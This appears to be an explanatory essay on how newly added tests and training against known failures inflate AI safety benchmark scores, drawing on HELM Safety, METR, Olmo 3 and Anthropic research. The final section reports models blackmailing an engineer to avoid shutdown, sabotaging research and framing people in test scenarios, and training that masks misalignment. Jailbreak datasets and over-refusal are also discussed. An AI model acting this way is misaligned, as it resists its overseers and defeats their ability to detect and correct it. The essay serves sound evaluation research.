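# How newly added tests can inflate a safety benchmark's domain score

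## What does a domain score claim to measure?

A safety benchmark is a collection of prompts and scenarios that researchers use to test how often an AI model behaves badly, for example by helping with a fraud or flattering the user. Many benchmarks sort their tests under headings such as honesty or misuse and report a single domain score for each. Developers cite benchmark results when they release a model, and auditors use them when advising on deployment. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that these results are also increasingly used in risk assessment under the EU AI Act.

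A domain score can rise for reasons other than better behaviour. Benchmark teams add tests over time, and some cover failures that developers already know about and train against. A model may score well on those tests, which raises the average, while its behaviour in the rest of the domain stays the same. No study appears to have measured this whole effect inside a single benchmark, so the evidence has to be combined from separate sources, with some inference.

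### From item to overall score

The smallest unit is the item, a single prompt or scenario that a model answers and a grader marks. A test is a set of items written to probe one failure mode, a recognisable kind of bad behaviour. The tests under one heading form a domain, and the domain scores together give an overall score.

Real benchmarks often skip a level. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford benchmark that combines five tests directly into one overall number. The table shows the size of each test as listed in that paper, along with two models' results, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected in November 2025. Higher scores mean safer models.

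| Test | What it probes | Listed items | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias, by multiple choice | 58,492 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, plainly harmful requests | 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some set in longer scenarios | 321 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies | 38,961 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
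| XSTest | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that look harmful | 450 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average | | | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The HELM team took all of these tests from the existing literature, which is common practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 43.3% contained items their creators had written by hand, 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by a language model (the categories overlap). For safety, what a test covers is more informative than where its items came from. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by type of risk and found that 81% covered only risks that were already well understood when the benchmark was written, so developers could have read about those risks too.

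A program grades multiple-choice answers by checking them against a key. In most safety benchmarks, another AI model judges free-text answers. HELM Safety averages the ratings from two such judges.

A domain score can depend heavily on the grader. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected one reply from each of 13 open models to every prompt in five safety benchmarks, then ran each benchmark's grader on every set of replies. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own grader marked 97% of replies unsafe, while a grader with stricter criteria for "unsafe" marked about 12%. Overall, swapping the grader changed the results more than swapping the prompts did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat that comparison as suggestive because they had so few models. Comparing a domain score across two years therefore requires checking that the grader stayed the same.

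That leaves the weights. A benchmark can give each item equal weight, so that large tests dominate, or give each test equal weight, so that a test of 100 items counts as much as one of 50,000. HELM Safety does the second, which is why Grok-4 averages 0.84 in spite of a 0.40 on HarmBench. Had the weights followed the listed sizes, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would have made up 99% of the total, and Grok-4 would have come out near 0.95. (In practice HELM runs only part of the largest tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page counts 995 items for that one.)

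The same choice arises within a single test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the 398 usable items of HarmBench's 400 in a later HELM release. Of those 398, 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright accounts for a quarter of the HarmBench score if each item has equal weight, but would account for a seventh if each of HarmBench's seven subject categories had equal weight.

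The choice of weights need not change how models rank. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, ranked 40 models by their average over its 100 tasks and again by their average over task categories, and the two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.988). Weights matter more when the question is whether one model's score went up, because the finding may then rest entirely on a small change in that score.

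Some schemes have no fixed weights. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers read the evidence on each company and give a letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The "Current Harms" domain includes HELM Safety and three other sources of benchmark results. One of these, AIR-Bench, sorts its prompts into many risk categories. The July 2026 edition added two indicators to the index, on safety incidents and military use, both in the "Current Harms" domain.

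### A claim wider than the items

People generally read a domain score as a sign of how a model will behave, not just as a record of how it answered 100 particular prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, treats this as the central problem of the field. According to the chapter, a score used to certify a system as safe becomes "a statement about a hidden property of the system".

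*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A domain score usually has to support a broader claim than either. A reader who sees 0.90 for honesty will assume that the model is mostly honest in conversations that look nothing like the test, including ones that nobody has thought to write a test for. Adding more items of the same kind gives a better estimate of generalized accuracy, but it can't show whether good behaviour on that kind of item carries over to the rest of the domain.

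There is evidence that a model's ability to handle one kind of request safely often carries over only partly to other kinds. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to the HarmBench results of 81 AI models, estimating separately how well each one handled direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. The first two abilities correlated at 0.785. The third correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on what a model memorised. A single HarmBench score combines all three abilities, so two models with the same score can have quite different weaknesses.

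A shared label doesn't guarantee that two benchmarks measure the same thing either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether two benchmarks that cover the same harm, such as privacy, rank models in the same order. If the label is meaningful, those rankings should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for two different harms. They did in four of ten harm categories. Fraud and adult content did fairly well on this test, while privacy and political campaigning did not.

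A domain score also depends on the conditions of the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under ordinary use on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. All the models tested did worse when prompts were designed to get around their safeguards.

The builders of these benchmarks are mostly frank about their limits, but people reading a leaderboard see the scores without these caveats. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that even the best performers on HELM Safety were very likely to behave unsafely in ways the benchmark did not cover. The Future of Life Institute advises treating benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

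Score inflation is the amount by which a score exceeds what the model's behaviour across the whole domain warrants. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a benchmark's honesty items, but would score 0.70 if it were tested on everything that belongs under honesty, with the same grader. The inflation is 0.20. The score is inflated only when it is used to measure honesty in general. A developer who says only that the model passed 90% of these items is making an accurate claim.

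This definition creates two difficulties. First, nobody can observe the 0.70 directly, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance with audit items, which are relevant to the domain but unfamiliar enough that preparing for the usual tests does not help. Second, someone has to decide what belongs in the domain and how much each part counts. People who disagree about whether copyright belongs under harmful refusal will also disagree about how inflated a HarmBench score is.

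### Training and its cutoff dates

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training and uses by far the most text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code, and the developer adjusts the model's internal settings after each batch of errors. The collection can contain anything people have published about AI failures, including research papers, news stories and the test items themselves. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing new entered the data.

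Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. In safety training, which comes afterwards, developers show the model examples of good replies, or have it write replies and reward the ones that people or other AI models rate higher. They choose many of the examples to address particular failures. Safety training uses far less data than pretraining and can continue for months after pretraining ends, so it has its own, later cutoff. The cutoff that a developer publishes often refers only to pretraining, so it is a poor guide to what the model has been trained on.

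### Three dates

In a hypothetical case, researchers in 2023 describe a failure in which a model gives a correct answer, then apologises and changes it when the user objects without giving a reason. Other groups publish papers on the failure and release datasets of such exchanges. In March 2026, a benchmark team writes 200 new items on the same pattern and adds them to its honesty domain as a test called Pushback. The team then tests a model whose pretraining data ended in June 2025 and whose safety training included new examples until January 2026.

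The test vintage, the date the team wrote the test or added it to the benchmark, is March 2026. The failure mode's publication date is 2023, when papers or public datasets began to describe it widely. The training cutoff is June 2025 for pretraining and January 2026 for safety training.

The model could not have trained on Pushback's items, because their vintage is later than the cutoffs. But the publication date is at least two years before the cutoffs, so the developer had time to train against the failure, though this does not prove that it did. Anyone who went by vintage alone would class Pushback as a new test and expect the model to be unprepared for it, which may be wrong. Conversely, a test from 2022 can remain unfamiliar if hardly anyone wrote about its failure mode and its items stayed private.

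### Rehearsal, contamination and the composition effect

Rehearsal is training a model on examples that resemble a test closely enough to improve the model's score, whether or not it saw the test's own items. In the invented case, the developer might have written 10,000 conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer, and rewarded the model for keeping that answer. The model would then do well on Pushback, but it might still make up a source when asked for one.

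This need not involve any deception. A model that has learned to hold its ground when users push back does behave better in those situations, and that is worth having. Stanford AIMS Lab's warning that training on benchmark-like data raises scores without raising capability is therefore a little too strong for a safety test. But the gain becomes misleading when readers treat it as evidence about honesty as a whole.

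Contamination is the narrowest form of rehearsal, in which the training data contains the test's own items or near copies of them. If the Pushback team had posted its 200 items on a public website in early 2025, and the developer had included that site in its pretraining data, the model could have memorized the expected replies. The AIMS chapter uses "contamination" more broadly, to include items from the same source that share a structure. Under the narrower definition, those items count as rehearsal but not contamination.

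The distinction matters because the usual precautions deal with contamination. MLCommons, for example, gave AILuminate public practice prompts and hidden test prompts to help prevent developers from overfitting their systems to the test. Hiding the items keeps them out of training data, but it can't stop a developer from training on the failure they test for. Comparing results on items from before and after a model's cutoff, one of the detection methods in the AIMS chapter, can't detect that kind of training either, so Pushback would pass that check.

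The composition effect is the part of a change in a domain score that comes from changing which tests are included or how they are weighted. For example, if a model scores 0.60 and 0.70 on the two tests in the honesty domain, its average is 0.65. Adding a third test, Pushback, on which it scores 0.95, raises the domain score to 0.75 if the tests are weighted equally. This happens without any further training or any change to the model's earlier answers. The size of the increase depends on the new test's weight and how far its score is from the old average.

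We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the new score is inflated. If the model would average 0.65 across everything that belongs under honesty, then 0.75 is too high by 0.10. But the two older tests may have been unusually hard. If the model would average 0.75 across the domain, the old score was too low and adding Pushback corrected it.

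## How can added tests raise a score when the model behaves the same?

A short formula gives the size of the composition effect. Let S_old be the model's average on the old tests, S_new its average on the added ones, and w the added tests' share of the total weight. The score on the enlarged benchmark is

(1 − w) × S_old + w × S_new

The score on the original benchmark was just S_old. Subtracting it leaves the composition effect:

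w × (S_new − S_old)

The part in brackets is the vintage gap, a model's average score on a domain's newer tests minus its average score on the older ones.

Suppose an honesty domain has ten tests, and a model averages 60 out of 100 on them. The benchmark team adds 15 tests for failures that developers already train against, and the model averages 92 on those. If every test counts equally, the added tests carry 15/25 of the weight, so w is 0.6. The new domain score is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 92, or 79.2. The score rises by 19.2 points, which is 0.6 times the 32-point gap between the two averages, although the model gives the same answers as before.

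A large gap has little effect if the added tests carry little weight. With w at 0.1, the same 32-point gap would move the score by about 3 points. If the model does worse on the added tests, the gap is negative and the score falls. That can easily happen when a team writes tests around known weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for example, reports results on safety tests that the company built from cases its existing models had handled poorly.

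Safety teams sometimes add enough material for this to matter. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update to Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model acts out scenarios with the model under test and other models score the transcripts. The update added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. If each scenario counts equally, w is about 0.39, so a ten-point gap between the added scenarios and the rest would shift the average by about four points.

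### When the model changes as well

The benchmark and the model often both change between two published scores. Suppose the developer releases a successor that scores 64 on the ten old tests and 92 on the 15 added ones. Its domain score is 80.8, which is 20.8 points above the 60 published for its predecessor. But the successor improved by only 4 points on the old tests. The other 16.8 points are a composition effect, equal to the added tests' share of the benchmark (0.6) times the 28-point gap between the successor's scores on the added and old tests.

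In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formal method for making this kind of split when comparing the death rates of two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because people of any given age are more likely to die, or because more of its people are old. Kitagawa's method separates the two contributions. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method in 1973, and Oaxaca used his to study the wage gap between men and women. In a benchmark, the tests correspond to the age groups, and their weights to each group's share of the population.

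There is more than one correct way to split the 20.8-point increase between improvement on the old tests and the change in the benchmark's composition. The old tests carried all of the weight in the original benchmark, so a four-point improvement on them adds 4 points under the original weighting. They carry 40% of the weight in the enlarged benchmark, so the same improvement adds 1.6 points under the new weighting. The remaining 16.8 or 19.2 points are then attributed to composition.

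| Weights used to value the change in behaviour | Behaviour | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Enlarged benchmark | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Average of the two | 2.8 | 18.0 |

Demographers often use the average, which avoids favouring either baseline. For a benchmark, the choice also depends on what data exist. Anyone can calculate the split of 4 and 16.8 without running the old model on the added tests, but this split counts everything that happened on those tests as composition, including real improvement.

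For instance, suppose the predecessor would have scored 70 on the added tests instead of 92. The published scores would still be 60 and 80.8, and the split based on the original weights would still be 4 and 16.8. But the predecessor would have scored 66 on the enlarged benchmark, so changed behaviour accounts for 14.8 points of the 20.8-point rise and composition for only 6. A developer who objects that "16.8 points of composition" hides real progress may therefore be right, and running the predecessor on the added tests would show whether they are.

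The evaluation nonprofit METR ran into the same ambiguity with real data. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a change to both the set of tasks and the software that runs them. METR tested OpenAI's o3 with all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. o3's estimated time horizon rose from 94 minutes with the old tasks and software to 119 minutes with the new ones.

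Changing the software first would have lowered the estimate from 94 minutes to 78, and changing the tasks would then have raised it by 41. In the other order, the new tasks would have raised it from 94 minutes to 116, and the new software would have added 3. So the new tasks contributed either 41 minutes or 22, depending on the order. The margins of error are wide, so some of that difference is probably noise. But even with perfect measurements, the two orders can give different answers when the effect of one change depends on the other.

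### A change of ranking

Added tests can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A averages 70 on the old tests and 80 on the added ones, while model B averages 55 and 95. A leads by 15 points on the first version of the benchmark. On the second version, with w at 0.6, A scores 76 and B scores 79. B moves ahead whenever the added tests carry more than half the weight, because A leads by 15 points on the old tests and B leads by 15 on the added ones.

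Something similar seems to have happened on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used index of AI capabilities that combines about ten tests. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, added three tests, removed three and changed the weighting, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On version 3.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to Aigazine, a small news site. On version 4.0, they scored 48 and 49, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

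A one-point lead could easily be noise, and the totals alone can't show which of the changes mattered. The effect on the level of the scores was more obvious, with the top score falling from 73 to 50. That drop doesn't mean the models became less capable over the new year.

### Counting items or counting tests

These examples give every test equal weight. If every item counts equally instead, w depends on how many items each test has. Suppose each of the ten old tests has 200 items and each of the 15 added tests has 40. The added tests then make up 600 of 2,600 items, so w falls from 0.6 to 0.23, and the domain score rises from 60 to 67.4 instead of 79.2. Model A would also still lead model B, 72 to 64.

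Weighting tests by their number of items can also make the effect larger. If the team had used a language model to write 1,000 items for each added test, w would be 0.88 and the score would be 88.2.

Giving each test equal weight is also partly arbitrary, because the score depends on how items are grouped into tests. If the team had grouped the same added items into five larger tests instead of 15, w would be a third and the score would be 70.7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this problem in its own method for combining results, where splitting a benchmark into two parts of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence even though the questions stay the same.

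In its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories into a single evaluation because they overlapped. That is a sensible reason, but an equally weighted average of OpenAI's categories now counts hate and harassment as one category instead of two.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied how much the mix of items matters in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, so a model that is good at biology can look good at science. When they removed items that were very similar to one another, accuracy barely changed on benchmarks where models did about equally well across topics, but it shifted significantly on benchmarks with uneven results. The formula predicts this, since changing the mix has no effect without a gap. However, they also removed a larger share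 of items from the uneven benchmarks, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Fixing the weights of broad categories gives some protection. Artificial Analysis now assigns 25% of its index to each of four categories, so adding five coding tests wouldn't increase coding's influence on the total, though it could still change the coding score. Similarly, fixed domain weights can keep a safety benchmark's honesty domain from gaining influence on the overall score as it grows, but they don't prevent added tests from inflating the honesty score.

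### Fixed cores

The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed core of tests and report its average alongside the full score in every version. In the example, the core average rises from 60 to 64 while the full score rises from 60 to 80.8, so readers could see that most of the increase did not come from the old tests.

Keeping a core takes little work, but the core has to stay exactly the same, including its grading. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most of the evaluated models moved by less than a point on the index, but one gained 2.7 points. In the honesty example, a 2.7-point shift would be more than half of the successor's real improvement on the old tests.

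Keeping a core of tests unchanged makes scores comparable over time, but it also keeps any faults that make those scores inaccurate. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Many of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

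Old tests also become too easy. Artificial Analysis dropped one of its science tests in September 2026 because the best models had reached its ceiling, and by November none of the tests in its January version remained in their original form. Within weeks of updating its suite, METR (2026) reported that even the enlarged version was nearly saturated, with few tasks left that the best models could not do. Developers also have longer to prepare for a safety core, so after several years a rising core score may itself reflect that preparation.

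Updating an index keeps it relevant but makes it less stable. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep its index stable during several major model launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly.

### Rescoring old models

The other direct approach is to run old models on the new version. This puts every model on the same tests and provides the predecessor's result on the added tests, which was missing from the successor example. Anthropic did this for Petri 2.0, running every model in its comparison on all 181 scenarios. Each model went through every scenario twice, once with each of two AI models conducting the conversation, and three AI judges scored each transcript. That came to 1,086 scores per model, which gives some idea of how much work this approach takes.

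OpenAI reports new safety results alongside results for selected earlier models. It warns against comparing the new results with figures from older reports, because policies, graders and datasets change. It also says the comparison figures come from the latest versions of the earlier models, so they may differ slightly from the figures at launch. A change in a rescored model's score may therefore partly reflect a small change in its behaviour.

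Many older models are no longer available. METR rescored 14 of the 33 models for which it had estimates. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn them, they would have needed major changes to the testing software, or they had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

Rescoring on the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, but raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation. Together, the changes made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time of the time horizon for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both sets of estimates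 available, so readers can check how much a trend depends on the version of the suite.

When a benchmark team rescores only some models, the rest drop out of the comparison. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka includes Intelligence Index scores in his online model gallery. He lists a model as "N/A" if it has no score on version 5.0, even if it had one on the previous version. This leaves gaps, but it is safer than mixing scores from different versions in one column.

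A related approach is to grade models against reference models scored on the same test. For its AILuminate grades, MLCommons compares each system with a composite of two small open models, the best performers of their size. If easy prompts raise every system's score by a similar amount, the reference score rises too and the grades stay roughly where they were. But if large developers have trained against the new prompts and the makers of the reference models have not, the large developers' grades will still improve.

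### Linking versions through shared models

If a team can't rescore everything, it can use the models it has scored on both versions to convert results from one version to the other. The simplest method is to subtract those models' average score change from every score on the new version.

Subtracting the average rise from a model's new score gives a good estimate of its score on the old version only if the added tests shift all models' scores by about the same amount. Model A moved from 70 to 76 and model B from 55 to 79, an average rise of 15 points. Suppose model C has taken only the new version and scored 80. Subtracting 15 gives an estimate of 65 on the old version, but the right figure is 74 if C's score rose as much as A's, or 56 if it rose as much as B's.

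Preparing models for known failures would break that condition. The models that took both versions tend to be older. If developers started training against the added failures only after those models came out, the link would be based on unprepared models. The conversion would then count later models' high scores on the added tests as improvement across the whole domain.

More elaborate methods link many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then chose the values that best predicted the results. Their method is related to the item response models used in educational testing. It needs many models tested on several of the same benchmarks, so they excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

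It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The assumption looks even weaker for safety, since Stewart and colleagues found that how models handled one kind of harmful request was only partly related to how they handled others.

Linked scores can also be hard to explain. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index based on this method, and a model's score can change slightly even when nobody has retested it, because each new result alters the estimates for everything else. *A Rosetta Stone* and the index both concern capability, not safety.

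*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, links older and newer models through ten anchor benchmarks. It tests whether those anchors are sound, then repeats the calculation with a different set to see whether contamination could have affected the result. A safety benchmark could do the same with its core tests. If dropping a few anchors changes the estimated trend a lot, the link between older and newer models is weak.

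METR used a cruder link for its longest trend. It had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones for later models. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days, which is somewhat reassuring. But the estimates for both GPT-4 versions fell sharply on rescoring, and if those for the three earlier models would have fallen too, the joined trend understates growth.

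### When is a composition effect inflation?

All these methods help show how much of a rise came from the change of tests, but not which mix of tests was right. Anthropic says that absolute scores on Petri depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", and advises readers to rely mainly on comparisons between models. But even comparisons can depend on the mix, as the ranking of A and B shows.

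As with Pushback, a composition effect is inflation only if the added tests represent the domain worse than the old ones did. The old and new scores can also both be wrong, in opposite directions. Suppose the model whose score rose from 60 to 79.2 with no change in behaviour would average 72 across the whole domain. The old score was then 12 points too low, and the new one is 7.2 points too high. The new score is inflated but is still the better estimate, so a team that went back to the old tests to remove the inflation would increase its error.

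## How does a model come to rehearse a known failure?

Added tests raise a domain score only if the model does better on them than on the old ones. One possible reason is that its developer has already trained it on the failure the new tests target. This usually starts when researchers describe a failure and publish a dataset of examples. The text may then enter the web crawls that developers use for pretraining. Developers also use the dataset, or new examples modelled on it, in safety training, and check their progress on similar tests. Later, a benchmark team adds a test for the same failure.

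### From a published dataset to safety training

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), for example, introduced WildJailbreak, a public dataset for training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardMix and used it to train a classifier that labels prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. Each project supplies training data and a matching test set.

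Adding WildJailbreak data to an existing training mix improved a model's result on HarmBench, a separate benchmark, by 85.1% in relative terms. Even 2,000 examples made a significant difference. A developer who wants a better HarmBench score can therefore get much of the improvement by training on a dataset that is free to download.

The web-crawl step is mostly inferred. Papers and public datasets sit on ordinary websites, so a crawl could easily pick them up, but outsiders can rarely check whether a particular page is in a model's pretraining data. The nearest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Anthropic models on synthetic documents written to resemble pretraining text. Some were stories about an AI that behaves well. The stories did not target the test scenarios, yet models trained on them misbehaved less in those scenarios.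 Published accounts of a real failure could plausibly shift behaviour too, for better or worse.

Safety training is easier to trace, at least for Olmo 3, because the nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes the training data for this family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of about 2.27 million prompts used to train the smaller reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 7B. About 4% are safety prompts: 41,100 from WildJailbreak, 38,315 from WildGuardMix and 10,227 from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. Nearly 12,000 prompts from the same three sources went into a later stage, which trains the model to favor the better of two replies.

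The Olmo team reused these safety prompts from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Ai2 released in 2024, and generated new replies to them with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix came out in June 2024, were added to Tülu 3 within months, and were still in use more than a year later.

The team also inherited the six safety tests it used to check progress during development. WildJailbreak-Test and WildGuard-Test are the test sets that accompany the training data. HarmBench, XSTest, Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger come from other projects, but the WildGuard classifier grades all six. Olmo 3's headline safety score averages these six tests, so it depends heavily on two projects that also supplied most of the safety prompts.

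The Olmo team filtered its training data for contamination. The filter splits text into overlapping runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and removes training examples that match at least half of a test item's runs. This catches copies and near copies. But changing one token in every eight leaves no matching runs, so a lightly reworded copy can get through, as can a new prompt written on the same pattern.

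The team ran four more safety tests that it had not used during development but that other developers commonly report. One of them, StrongReject, consists of jailbreaks and was new to the Olmo suite, but the model had already trained on tens of thousands of prompts targeting the same failure. The team left all four tests out of the safety average, so they caused no composition effect.

### Did the training carry over?

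If rehearsal matters, Olmo should do relatively well on the tests closest to its training data. The table uses results from *Olmo 3* to compare Olmo 3 Think 7B with two models of similar size and average safety score. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Relation to Olmo's safety training | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak-Test, harmful prompts | Companion to training data | 39.0 | 12.3 | 28.7 |
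| WildJailbreak-Test, harmless prompts | Companion to training data | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.3 |
| WildGuard-Test | Companion to training data | 93.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Used in development | 72.0 | 56.7 | 62.6 |
| HarmBench | Used in development | 75.4 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| XSTest | Used in development | 90.9 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Used in development | 23.4 | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Average of the six development tests | | 70.7 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
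| StrongReject | Not used in development | 79.0 | 73.4 | 85.6 |

Olmo beats the other two models on the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak-Test and on WildGuard-Test, but it trails them by about 30 points on Do-Anything-Now, another test made up of jailbreaks, in a well-known style. Training on 41,100 WildJailbreak prompts therefore did not teach Olmo to resist jailbreaks in general. This pattern fits rehearsal but doesn't prove it, because the other two developers may have trained on jailbreak data of their own, and Olmo also leads on JailbreakTrigger, which has no such tie to Olmo's training data.

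The other tests held back from development are less useful for checking this. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed how 100 models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two main abilities behind the scores, safety and general reasoning. Scores on two of the held-back tests, BBQ and WMDP, depended mainly on reasoning. A third, ToxiGen, had an average score of 92%, which is too high to distinguish models well. StrongReject tracked safety, as did most of the jailbreak tests used in development. StrongReject therefore shows how well Olmo handles new jailbreaks, but not whether the model became safer in other ways.

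A later version of the larger Olmo model improved more broadly, with gains well beyond the companion tests. The team continued reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training rewards the better ones, for about three times as many steps on the same dataset. The model's score rose from 25.6 to 71.7 on WildJailbreak-Test's harmful prompts, from 20.2 to 54.7 on Do-Anything-Now, and from 80.8 to 90.5 on StrongReject.

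The model also answered slightly fewer of WildJailbreak-Test's harmless prompts, down from 99.7% to 92.3%. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that models trained only on harmful prompts learn to refuse too much, which is why WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. A high safety average can hide excessive refusal. K2-V2 Instruct, a larger model in the same comparison, had a higher safety average (88.5) than any version of Olmo 3 Think but answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak-Test's harmless prompts.

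### How close is the training to the test?

Training can resemble a test in several ways, and each leads to a different prediction about a new test. The table's example is Pushback, the invented test in which a user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason.

| Training and test share | Example for Pushback | Where scores should rise |
|---|---|---|
| The same item | Pushback's own conversations | On those items, and on any new test that reuses them |
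| A paraphrase | Pushback's conversations in different words | On a new test that rewrites old items |
| A scenario template | Other conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer | On new tests with the same set-up |
| A failure mode | Conversations in which a user wants praise for a weak essay | On most tests of giving in to users, whatever the format |
| A principle | Conversations that explain why an honest answer matters even when it is unwelcome | Across the honesty domain, including tests for made-up sources |

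Writing new test items and keeping them private prevents a model from training on those items or paraphrases of them, but not from training on the same template, failure mode or principle. Training on the same template or failure mode is the most likely to inflate a domain score, because the model's behaviour in the rest of the domain may not change. Training on a shared principle also raises the score, but at least part of that increase is deserved because the model behaves better elsewhere too.

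The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and a small change in form can matter a lot. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model whose added safety data contained only plainly worded prompts did best against plainly worded harmful requests but improved only slightly against jailbreaks. Someone might describe training on either kind of prompt as training against harmful requests.

Training on prompts similar to a test's doesn't guarantee a good result either. After training on WildJailbreak prompts, Olmo 3 Think 7B still resisted only 39% of the harmful prompts in the companion test. The replies in the training data also affect what the model learns, as Anthropic found when it trained against one of its own tests.

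### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown, and called this agentic misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues then investigated which kinds of training would fix it. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They also ran a broader automated audit, which the training did not target.

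The researchers chose the models partly for their age. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, used in most of the experiments, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios. Models that had read about the scenarios might have recognised them and behaved well for that reason, or copied the behaviour described. The new training might then have seemed to work because it brought out what the models had already read. With the older models, the researchers could attribute an improvement to the data they had added.

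This control covers only pretraining. Anthropic used scenarios resembling the test in the safety training of two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pretraining data for Haiku 4.5 could not have included descriptions of the test, but the released version was later trained on these similar scenarios. The main results come from Sonnet 4, which was trained on neither descriptions of the test nor scenarios resembling it.

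The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI resisted the temptation. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%.

Next they improved the replies by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, for example to think carefully about its role and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The AI in the transcripts made the same choices but discussed the ethical reasons more. Training on these replies cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

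Training on test-like scenarios nearly solved the problem as measured by the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

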